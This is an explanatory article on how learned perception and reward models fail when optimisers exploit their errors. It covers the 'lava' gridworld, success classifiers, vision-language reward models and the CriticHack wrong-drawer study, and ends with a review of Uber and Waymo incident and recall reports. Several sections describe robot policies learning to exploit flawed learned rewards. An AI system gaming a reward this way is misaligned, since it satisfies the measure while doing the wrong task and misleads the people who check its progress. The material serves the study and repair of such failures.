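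Real cases lie in between. If the five are equally likely to share one label or to have independent labels, a false target appears with probability (0.33 + 0.87)/2, or 0.60. For the bell-curve errors in Smith and Winkler's illustration, if every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With fifteen options and a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 1.74 standard deviations to about 0.55. The error shared by all the options raises or lowers them together, so it doesn't affect which one comes first.

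That shared part still affects the comparison between lava and dirt. When all five cells get the label "target", Rob sees a large target instead of perhaps one odd cell, and smoothing the map by comparing neighbouring cells won't remove it. When all five get the label "dirt", nothing attracts him, but he sees an unbroken path across the lava. Correlation lowers the chance of a false target and makes the mistakes more uniform. Drift towards the average has a similar effect, since Kang and colleagues found that outputs on unfamiliar inputs also become more alike.

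### Why good test results don't rule this out

Even if Alice's classifier did well on test images, a planner that relies on it could still choose badly. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, a true outcome rises steadily as a setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to zero by the time the setting reaches 1. A straight line through the origin is fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over the whole range. If the peak outcome is 1, the line's average squared error is only about 0.003. But the line is highest at a setting of 1, so an optimiser picks that setting, where the line predicts an outcome of 0.995 and the true outcome is 0.

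The model is inaccurate on only 1% of the range, but the optimiser selects inputs from that 1% because the model is inaccurate there. Overall accuracy measures performance on the data Alice collected, but once Rob is driving, the planner's choices determine which inputs matter.

Bastani and colleagues tested this on a more realistic problem by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities, with no assignment able to raise the expected employment rate. They trained prediction models, optimised the assignments, and used predictions from such models to evaluate the results. The models predicted gains of around 60%. Using a second model trained on separate data doesn't solve the problem in general, because two models of the same kind can share a bias. The same concern applies to checking Rob's route with a second classifier trained on more lawns and dirt paths. Recording what happens on the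 routes a robot chooses is a sounder check, though with lava this means discovering the error only after the robot has driven into it.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate towards the value expected from past experience. If the errors are as large as the real differences between options, the corrected value lies halfway between the estimate and the past average. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that choosing by such corrected values removes the expected disappointment if the assumed distributions of true values and errors are right. Alice's experience doesn't include lava. If she corrects a false target's reward of +1 halfway towards her average of +0.3, the result is +0.65, still more than six times the reward for dirt. The correction works against noise on familiar terrain, but on lava it pulls the reward towards an average that is 10.3 above the true reward.

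### How one bad cell changes the value of distant ones

Rob doesn't need to be next to the false target to be drawn to it. Many planners assign each position a value, which is the most reward the robot can collect from there in the moves it has left. The planner computes the values backwards. With n moves left, the value of a cell s is

Vₙ(s) = max [r(s′) + Vₙ₋₁(s′)]

where s′ ranges over the cells Rob can reach in one move, including the one he is on, and V₀ is zero everywhere. In words, Rob looks for the move with the best sum of immediate reward and value afterwards.

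Suppose one lava cell in a large field of dirt is labelled "target". With one move left, the cells next to it are worth 1, because Rob could move onto it, and cells further away are worth 0.1. With two moves left, its neighbours are worth 2, because Rob could move onto the false target and stay there. Cells two moves away are worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, and cells three moves away are worth 0.2. Each round of the calculation carries the false reward one cell further out. After 20 rounds on an open grid, the one wrong label raises the values of the 840 other cells within 20 moves.

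The error also grows as it spreads, because the calculation assumes that Rob can collect +1 on every remaining move. With 20 moves left and the false target five moves away, the plan is expected to earn 4 × 0.1 + 16 × 1 = 16.4. If the real target is 12 moves away in the other direction, going there earns 11 × 0.1 + 9 × 1 = 10.1, so Rob heads towards the lava. If the lava destroys him on arrival, the plan's true total is 0.4 − 10 = −9.6.

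Rewards that are too high spread to the values of other cells more easily than rewards that are too low, because the formula takes a maximum at every step. If the classifier mistakes a patch of dirt for something terrible, other cells' values usually change little, because a route around the patch is often just as good. But a cell with too high a reward raises the value of every cell from which Rob could profitably reach it. The same maximisation applies when a robot learns a policy from the reward in advance instead of planning as it drives.

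Off-road vehicles are usually less exposed to false targets than Rob is, because their goal doesn't come from the terrain classifier. The planner in Meng and colleagues' TerrainNet adds the terrain cost and the distance to a goal the vehicle already has at every point along a candidate trajectory. A wrong terrain label can't create a new goal, but if it makes the terrain cost too low, it creates a false shortcut by lowering the total cost of every trajectory across that terrain. The planner then averages the candidate trajectories, with weights that depend on their costs, so the vehicle's path shifts towards the false shortcut even if no single candidate dominates the average.

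### When the error does no harm

A wrong reward affects Rob's behaviour only if it changes which route scores highest. If Rob has 20 moves left, with the real target 3 moves away and the false one 19 moves away in the other direction, the route to the real target scores 18.2 and the route to the false one scores 3.8. Rob never goes near the lava, so nobody watching him would learn that the label was wrong.

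The optimiser's curse also weakens as the gap between the options' true values widens, though less quickly than first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes an error in the original paper's simulation of three options. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07, and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time.

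Rob may also avoid the lava by luck, if the classifier gives it a label with a low reward. If the label is "grass", he will avoid the lava wherever a dirt route is equally short, but −0.2 per cell is only a mild deterrent. Suppose five lava cells labelled "grass" lie between Rob and the target, and the way round on dirt takes two extra moves. Driving straight across scores 5 × (−0.2) = −1. The detour scores 7 × 0.1 = 0.7, minus 2 for reaching the target two moves later, which leaves −1.3. Rob drives across the lava because that scores 0.3 more. A linear reward of −5.9 per cell, like the one in the table of raw features, would have kept him off it.

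A second sensor can help if it measures something that the classifier gets wrong. *GANav*'s cost map is the sum of its terrain costs and a separate elevation cost map, so a steep bank keeps a high cost even if the camera network labels it smooth. In its longest driving tests, *How Does It Feel?* combined learned costs with a layer that marks tall obstacles as lethal regardless of their learned costs. On one test course, the small obstacles along a trail were too low for that layer to register. Neither method would help much with flat lava, which has no height to measure.

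The reward also depends on how the software combines the sensors' readings. In a variation on the lava story, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give Rob two sensors that agree on all familiar terrain, but on lava one indicates grass and the other indicates target. If Alice's reward gives the two equal weight, lava scores (−0.2 + 1)/2 = +0.4, four times as much as dirt. If the software takes the lower of the two rewards, lava scores −0.2, which is less than dirt, so Rob has a reason to avoid it.

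Some newer systems let the learned model override the geometric map. In *PIVOT* (2026), a navigation method for off-road robots, the planner normally heavily penalizes areas that the geometric map marks as blocked. If it can't find a path, a model that processes images and text assesses the blocked terrain, and the software lowers the penalty for regions that the model rates as easier. The robot continues if this opens a path and requests human help if not. This is useful when the obstacle is tall grass that a vehicle could push through. But it also means that the geometric map restricts the planner least when every familiar route is closed, and an unfamiliar patch that the model wrongly rates as easy could become the only way forward.

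## Do learned visual rewards fail in the same way when they train a robot?

Rob's software has a perception module and a separate formula that turns the module's output into a reward. In some other robots, a neural network processes camera images of the robot's attempt at a task, such as opening a drawer, and outputs the reward directly. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's policy, often over thousands of attempts, so that later attempts score higher.

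When a robot learns from a visual reward, its own search can produce the unfamiliar inputs. The policy varies its movements, and some variations lead to images unlike anything in the reward network's training data. If the network gives one of those images a high score by mistake, the algorithm makes the policy produce more like it. Rob's planner could only pick errors from a fixed map, which already included the lava, but a learning policy keeps generating new images that the network might score wrongly.

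### Success classifiers

The simplest visual reward is a success classifier. A person supplies images of the finished task, engineers add images of failures, and a network learns to tell the two apart. The reward is the network's estimated probability of success. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, warned that a policy can learn to exploit such a classifier, and that it is unclear how to choose the failure images. If the task is to put a mug on a coaster, for example, nobody can photograph in advance every way a robot might fail.

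After each round of attempts, the VICE method retrains the classifier with the person's examples as successes and images from the policy's latest attempts as failures. A state that the classifier mistook for a success in one round therefore counts as a failure in the next, and its score drops. Once the policy starts to succeed, its real successes also count as failures, so the classifier's formula includes the policy's action probabilities to correct for this.

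Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from random movements. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. On average, the robot ended 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. With a true success signal, which gave a reward only inside the goal region, it ended 1.61 metres away. Even this correct reward was hard to learn from because it came so rarely, so false successes may explain only part of the fixed classifier's poor result.

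Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to a real robot arm in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. They say the problem arises because the policy can reach images that the classifier never trained on, for which its probabilities are wrong. To correct this, the software asks a person for labels at regular intervals. It picks the image with the highest success probability since the last query, and the person marks it as a success or a failure.

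Singh and colleagues found that asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain, which is the more usual choice, did not work very well. Training pushes the policy toward high scores, so the harmful errors are high-scoring images that do not show success. The table shows how often each method succeeded in ten trials per task.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Human answers | Failures from the policy | Both |
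|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The combined method needed 80 images of success for each task, between 25 and 75 answers, and one to four hours of practice.

### Freezing the reward

Both remedies keep correcting the classifier as the policy explores, but the correction stops if engineers freeze the reward and reuse it to train another policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in simulations without camera images. They trained a reward network alongside one policy, froze the network, and then used it to train a new policy from scratch.

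One environment had two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the true reward was for staying in the inner room. The first policy mostly stayed there, so the network received little data about the outer room and gave some states there high rewards that the data didn't justify. When one of these false rewards exceeded every reward in the inner room, it could lead the new policy to leave. Some new policies did better than the first, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no true reward.

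This resembles the lava story, because the data left the reward undetermined in one region and optimisation led the policy there. Averaging the rewards of five networks solved the problem in this environment, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first. The networks gave different rewards in the outer room, so averaging lowered the highest false rewards. Averaging would help less with errors that the networks share, such as the wrong labels that D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers had in common.

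In a second simulation, with a running robot, McKinney and colleagues trained the first policy for longer between rounds of data collection. The first policy improved, but the new policies got worse. They suspect that the reward network was trained mostly on examples of good running, so its rewards were a poor guide for a policy that could not yet run.

### One reward model for many robots

Training a new reward for every task takes a lot of work, so several groups now build general-purpose reward models. Most start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They score a video of an attempt against a written instruction. Engineers typically freeze these models before using them to train a policy.

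*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot. Each model scored the attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error against human-verified scores, at 0.665 points, and the worst model's was 1.607.

Accuracy varied greatly between robots and scenes. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an average error of 0.811 overall, but 0.283 on one collection of videos and 1.366 on another. RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot, about twice its overall average. Someone who buys a new robot therefore can't infer from a model's overall average how well it will score that robot's attempts. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

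Another difficulty is that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video short. Without these examples in training, their smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error hardly changed on one robot platform whose real failures were still in the training data, so the model evidently learned little from those failures about failures on other robots.

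In simulated tasks, more accurate reward models trained better policies, with a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance. On a real arm, training with RoboReward 8B raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5% to 50%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. When a person gave the rewards, the success rates were 75% and 90%. Each rate comes from only 20 trials, so the drawer results with RoboReward's and the person's rewards differ by two trials.

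In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, including many failures. They point out that reward models must often score out-of-distribution attempts, such as failures that a policy produces while exploring. From successful demonstrations, the model learns to predict progress, which is labelled as rising steadily from the start of the video to the end. Failed attempts have no such label, so the model also learns to predict which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. Some training clips run backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. In six scenes absent from the training data, Robometer was 32% better than earlier models at telling successful attempts from poor ones.

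A reward model doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained one to place a frame on an eleven-step progress scale. It chose the exact step only 13.9% of the time and came within two steps about half the time. Its scores still improved policies on simulated tasks absent from its training data, and on four real tasks across two robot platforms. Errors that don't consistently favour a particular wrong behaviour may do little more than slow learning.

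### The same attempt in different words

The instruction given to a reward model can also be unfamiliar. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) kept the robot's attempt fixed and reworded the instruction. In one example, a model gave the same video opposite scores for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

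Their benchmark has 2,390 trajectories and 21,673 rewordings, about nine for each trajectory. Three language models checked that each rewording kept the meaning. In a sample of 210 rewordings, these language models caught 24 of the 25 that human annotators had rejected. The researchers counted a contradiction when a model gave the same trajectory a failing score of 1 or 2 under one wording and a passing score of 4 or 5 under another.

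| Model | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action reworded as goal, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |

These percentages count any contradiction among several wordings, so a single rewording produces fewer contradictions. In the last column, for example, one rewording reversed GPT-5.1's verdict 10.1% of the time. RoboReward's low percentages suggest that training on robot videos helps, but the test videos come from the same collections as its training data, which gives it an advantage.

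Jeung and colleagues also had models pick the best of several recorded attempts. Among models with similar average error, those with fewer contradictions picked better attempts. A training run often uses the same instruction throughout, so the contradiction would never appear, and the policy would train on whatever errors came with the engineer's chosen wording.

### The wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, shows that a policy can improve at its task while also making a particular mistake more often. In the simulation, a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further.

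The robot used a diffusion policy, which generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The researchers trained it for 5,040 attempts per run, with Robometer's estimated probability of success as the reward. As a control, they repeated the training with the simulator's measure of task completion as the reward instead. They ran each version five times from the same starting policy and tested the resulting policies on 512 simulated starting conditions.

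Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Training with Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training on true completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The Robometer and true-completion versions differed only in the reward, so the Robometer reward caused the extra failures. Training with RoboReward 8B had a similar effect, raising success by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6.

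Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each condition. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on true completion in 10.0%. Training with Robometer clearly led to more of these errors than training on true completion, but the size of the difference is uncertain: it was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

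An engineer who checked only whether success was rising would have approved the training with Robometer. Testing Robometer's accuracy beforehand would not have helped much either. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

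The overall AUROC averages the AUROCs for each kind of failure, weighted by how common each kind is. Wrong-object failures were about 17% of all failures. In most of the others, the robot made little progress and Robometer correctly gave it low scores. These easy cases raised the average and hid the problem with wrong-object failures.

### Why low error can still mean high regret

Luo and colleagues cite a more general result, which Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state in their paper's title: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best possible policy. The reason is much the same as in Bastani and colleagues' example, where a straight line fitted well on average but was wrong at the point the optimiser chose.

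Requiring a lower average error may not prevent high regret. If a reward model's only mistake is to score one kind of failure as 1 instead of 0, and that failure makes up 1% of its test videos, its average error is 0.01. A policy that always fails in this way still has the largest possible regret. An error limit of 0.001 would exclude this model, but not one that makes the same mistake about a failure that appears in 0.1% of the videos. Low error guarantees low regret only when the error is small compared with the share of test videos that show each behaviour the policy could adopt, and a robot can fail in many rare ways.

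### Which behaviours grow

Engineers often limit how far a policy can move by adding a penalty for departing from the starting policy. With such a penalty, the best policy under the learned reward has a known form. Each attempt's new probability is proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty and less change. Under a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. It doesn't need to outscore success.

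On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The table applies the formula as if every attempt received the average score for its outcome. With a β of 0.5, the formula matches the measured fall in other failures, so the useful comparison is how the remaining attempts divide between successes and wrong-object failures.

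| Outcome | Share before | Average score | Share after, by the formula | Share after, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Success and wrong-object failures both become more common as low-scoring failures become rarer, much as in the experiment. The formula is only approximate here because training can also produce new movements. If optimisation is strong enough, the highest-scoring outcome becomes dominant. In a variant where the policy chose among 24 fixed noise sequences, one training algorithm converged on sequences that led to the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell.

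Sometimes an outcome's score should be compared with the score of a specific alternative rather than the average over all attempts. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it was mostly in place of the target. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores of those two outcomes. Their general rule is that an outcome becomes more common when it scores higher than the outcomes it would replace.

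Before training, the researchers used the rule to predict whether decoy stacks would increase in three arrangements of the cubes. Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position. With a similar red decoy in that position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted an increase. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two arrangements they predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.

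The rule predicted the right direction in all nine sets of training runs on the two tasks, and the researchers had made seven of those predictions before training. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts by the starting policy, far fewer than a training run requires. But someone has to define the wrong outcome and label it, so the check can't find a failure that nobody has thought of.

None of this shows that the wrong-drawer videos were out-of-distribution for Robometer. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, so the search didn't depend on finding a new behaviour. Luo and colleagues attribute the false scores to Robometer's failure to connect the instruction to the right object. When they changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. The cause is therefore different from the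 one in the lava story, but optimisation amplifies a false score whatever its cause.

### Changing what the reward measures

Training more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures, so Luo and colleagues changed the reward. After each simulated attempt, their software copies the final scene, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, and renders the images again for Robometer to score. If the robot opens the upper drawer when the instruction doesn't name it, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so opening it earns nothing.

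With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 points, about the same as with true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking arrangement where the rate of decoy stacks had reached 69%, that rate fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

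A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. The repair itself requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it suits policies trained in simulation and then transferred to a real robot.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Pixels* that trained visual reward models overfit to appearance and give the wrong scores to scenes that mean the same thing but look different. Their software tracks points on the gripper and the relevant objects instead of scoring whole images, and a short program estimates progress from how those points move. The program learned from five demonstrations. In tests on a real arm, it worked without retraining when the positions, camera view or objects changed.

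The reward is based on the change in estimated progress, so the robot loses about as much reward by undoing a step as it gains by repeating it. This prevents the kind of exploit that Fu and colleagues describe, in which a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt keeps dumping the dirt and picking it up again. In theory, adding such a reward to a separate success signal doesn't change which policy is best. If opening the wrong drawer triggers that success signal, the best policy can still be one that opens the wrong drawer.

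## What has happened when deployed vehicles met scenes their software handled badly?

Luo and colleagues repeated the training with a different reward, which showed that Robometer's reward had caused the extra wrong-drawer failures. Investigators can't repeat a road accident this way, so the best evidence for vehicles on public roads comes from crash investigations and from the recall reports that manufacturers send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Some of these documents are detailed enough to show whether the percept, the reward or the car's response was at fault, while others fit two or three explanations equally well.

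### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software did in the last six seconds before the crash.

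The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the usual goal for that class, such as following a lane, and from the object's earlier detected positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using those earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it assumed they would stay where they were.

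| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
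| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving sideways. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

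Uber's software had the "other" class that Alice's classifier lacked, but it didn't help. The software counted an "other" object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path, so it treated an unknown object beside the car's lane less cautiously than a human driver probably would. An "other" label makes a robot cautious only if its planner treats unknown objects cautiously.

The delay left the car too little room to stop. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, stopping from 45 mph takes a little over 40 metres. The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, but only about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before it, when the software first recognised an emergency.

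The software then waited one second before it could brake. Uber had built in this delay because it was worried about false alarms and wanted time for the software to check the hazard or for the operator to take over. By the end of that second, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash. Uber had designed the software to respond in that situation with an audible alert and a gradual slowdown, without braking hard to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

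This was a percept fault followed by a fault in the response. The NTSB attributes the wrong labels and predictions to a design that made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. This omission resembles Alice's failure to think of lava. But the NTSB does not report whether the training data included people pushing bicycles, so readers cannot tell from its account whether the woman was an out-of-distribution input. The road was familiar, since Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

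The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her, and it listed Uber's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber's system also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the system was driving. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that braking active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

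Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber made this claim about its own software and an accident whose details it already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

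Prediction can also fail when an object moves unusually. In December 2023, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, made contact with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards in Phoenix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes the risk as an incorrect prediction of another vehicle's future motion. The case is a little like the leaf-covered ground in *STERLING*, because the truck's appearance was a poor guide to how it would move.

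### A pole with a low damage score

Another Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on May 21, 2024, while pulling over at low speed with no passengers. The company recalled the software on 672 vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only when four conditions held together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
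- The perception system "assigned a low damage score" to the pole.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Of all the official reports discussed here, this one comes closest to describing a false reward evaluation. A low damage score presumably meant that the software expected little harm from hitting the object, as it might for a plastic bag. On that reading, the car detected the object but underestimated the harm of hitting it, which is a reward fault. But the score came from the perception system, so percept and reward are hard to separate. Waymo doesn't explain how the software computes the score or say whether it had recognised the object as a pole. The company entered "NR" (not reported) for the cause of the defect.

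Utility poles are also common in alleys, so the case is weak evidence about novelty. *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous vehicle safety blog, suggests that the car would probably have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. The false score mattered once the car pulled over and the map showed the space around the pole as a place to stop. The post also raises the question of how low scores for poles got through reviews, simulation and road testing. Part of the answer may be that the four conditions rarely all hold at once. A test car could drive past thousands of poles whose scores were too low without touching one, just as Rob never goes near the falsely labelled lava when the real target is closer.

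Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added hard road edges to the map. The map change does not depend on the damage score, so it can keep a car away from a pole even if the score is still wrong.

### Flood water that the car had detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood, in San Antonio, swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) described the defect as software that may allow a car to "slow and then drive into standing water" on higher-speed roads.

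Unlike Alice's classifier, which gave no indication that lava was dangerous, this car's software registered a possible hazard and slowed the car, so a meaningless label can't be the whole explanation. Two other explanations fit Waymo's description. The cause may have been a reward fault, in which the penalty for entering the water was too low relative to the penalty for stopping on a fast road, where a stationary car is also a hazard. Or it may have been a planning fault, in which a rule slowed the car for possible flooding but never required it to stop. The recall covers only higher-speed roads, which may be significant, but Waymo left the field for the cause blank.

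On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim remedy that used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This protects a car without correcting its perception or cost function, but only if someone can forecast where the water will be. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after the company's first attempt to address the problem.

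In its May filing, Waymo said it was still developing the final remedy. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that Waymo had responded to the recall by tightening its weather limits and was still developing further software safeguards.

### Construction zones and a remedy for every fault

In June 2026, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into closed freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" not recognising the construction zone. The first would be a reward fault, or perhaps a faulty planning rule, and the second would be a percept fault. The "and/or" leaves open how often each occurred.

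The individual events are slightly clearer. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and the company gives both explanations for these events. We would expect such clusters when every car runs the same software. Similar scenes produce the same error, as with Rob's patches of identical lava, and a fleet can repeat it several times in a day.

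Waymo's software remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may already be in one. These changes address the percept, the valuation and the response, respectively, which was sensible if the company could not tell which fault mattered most. Every affected car had the new software by June 29.

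Waymo's corrective actions did not prevent new incidents. In November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard" and noted that the new incidents followed the corrective actions. Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere. On November 19, it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that a remedy was still in progress. The incidents had caused no collisions or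 injuries.

The public documents don't show whether the new closures looked different from those Waymo used to test its remedy, or whether the remedy was too weak even for familiar ones.

A car can also recognise an object and still respond wrongly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The cars had evidently responded to the bus at first, so driving on looks like a fault in the response, although they may also have lost track of the lights. A software update was supposed to fix this too. NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

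### Cars that stopped and blocked the road

A car can also fail by being too cautious. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. A photo caption in the article describes one car as unable to detect traffic lights, which would make this a percept fault.

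Waymo gave a different explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), where it wrote that the outage affected nearly a third of the city. According to a passage from the post quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the software treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends the company a request to confirm that its choice is safe. So many cars did this at once that the requests formed a backlog, and some cars waited in traffic for a response.

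If that account is right, the cars had a suitable rule for the scene and mostly followed it. The problem was their response to uncertainty, which works for a single car but fails when hundreds use it for the same reason. Stanford CIS adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so certain cars might have had to move before others could. That is difficult to arrange if the software and the remote staff handle each car separately.

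Waymo told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It also announced an update that would let them cross dark intersections "more decisively" (quoted in Smart Cities Dive). Cars that ask for confirmation less often should block fewer streets, but a person is also less likely to check the decision when a car has misjudged an intersection.

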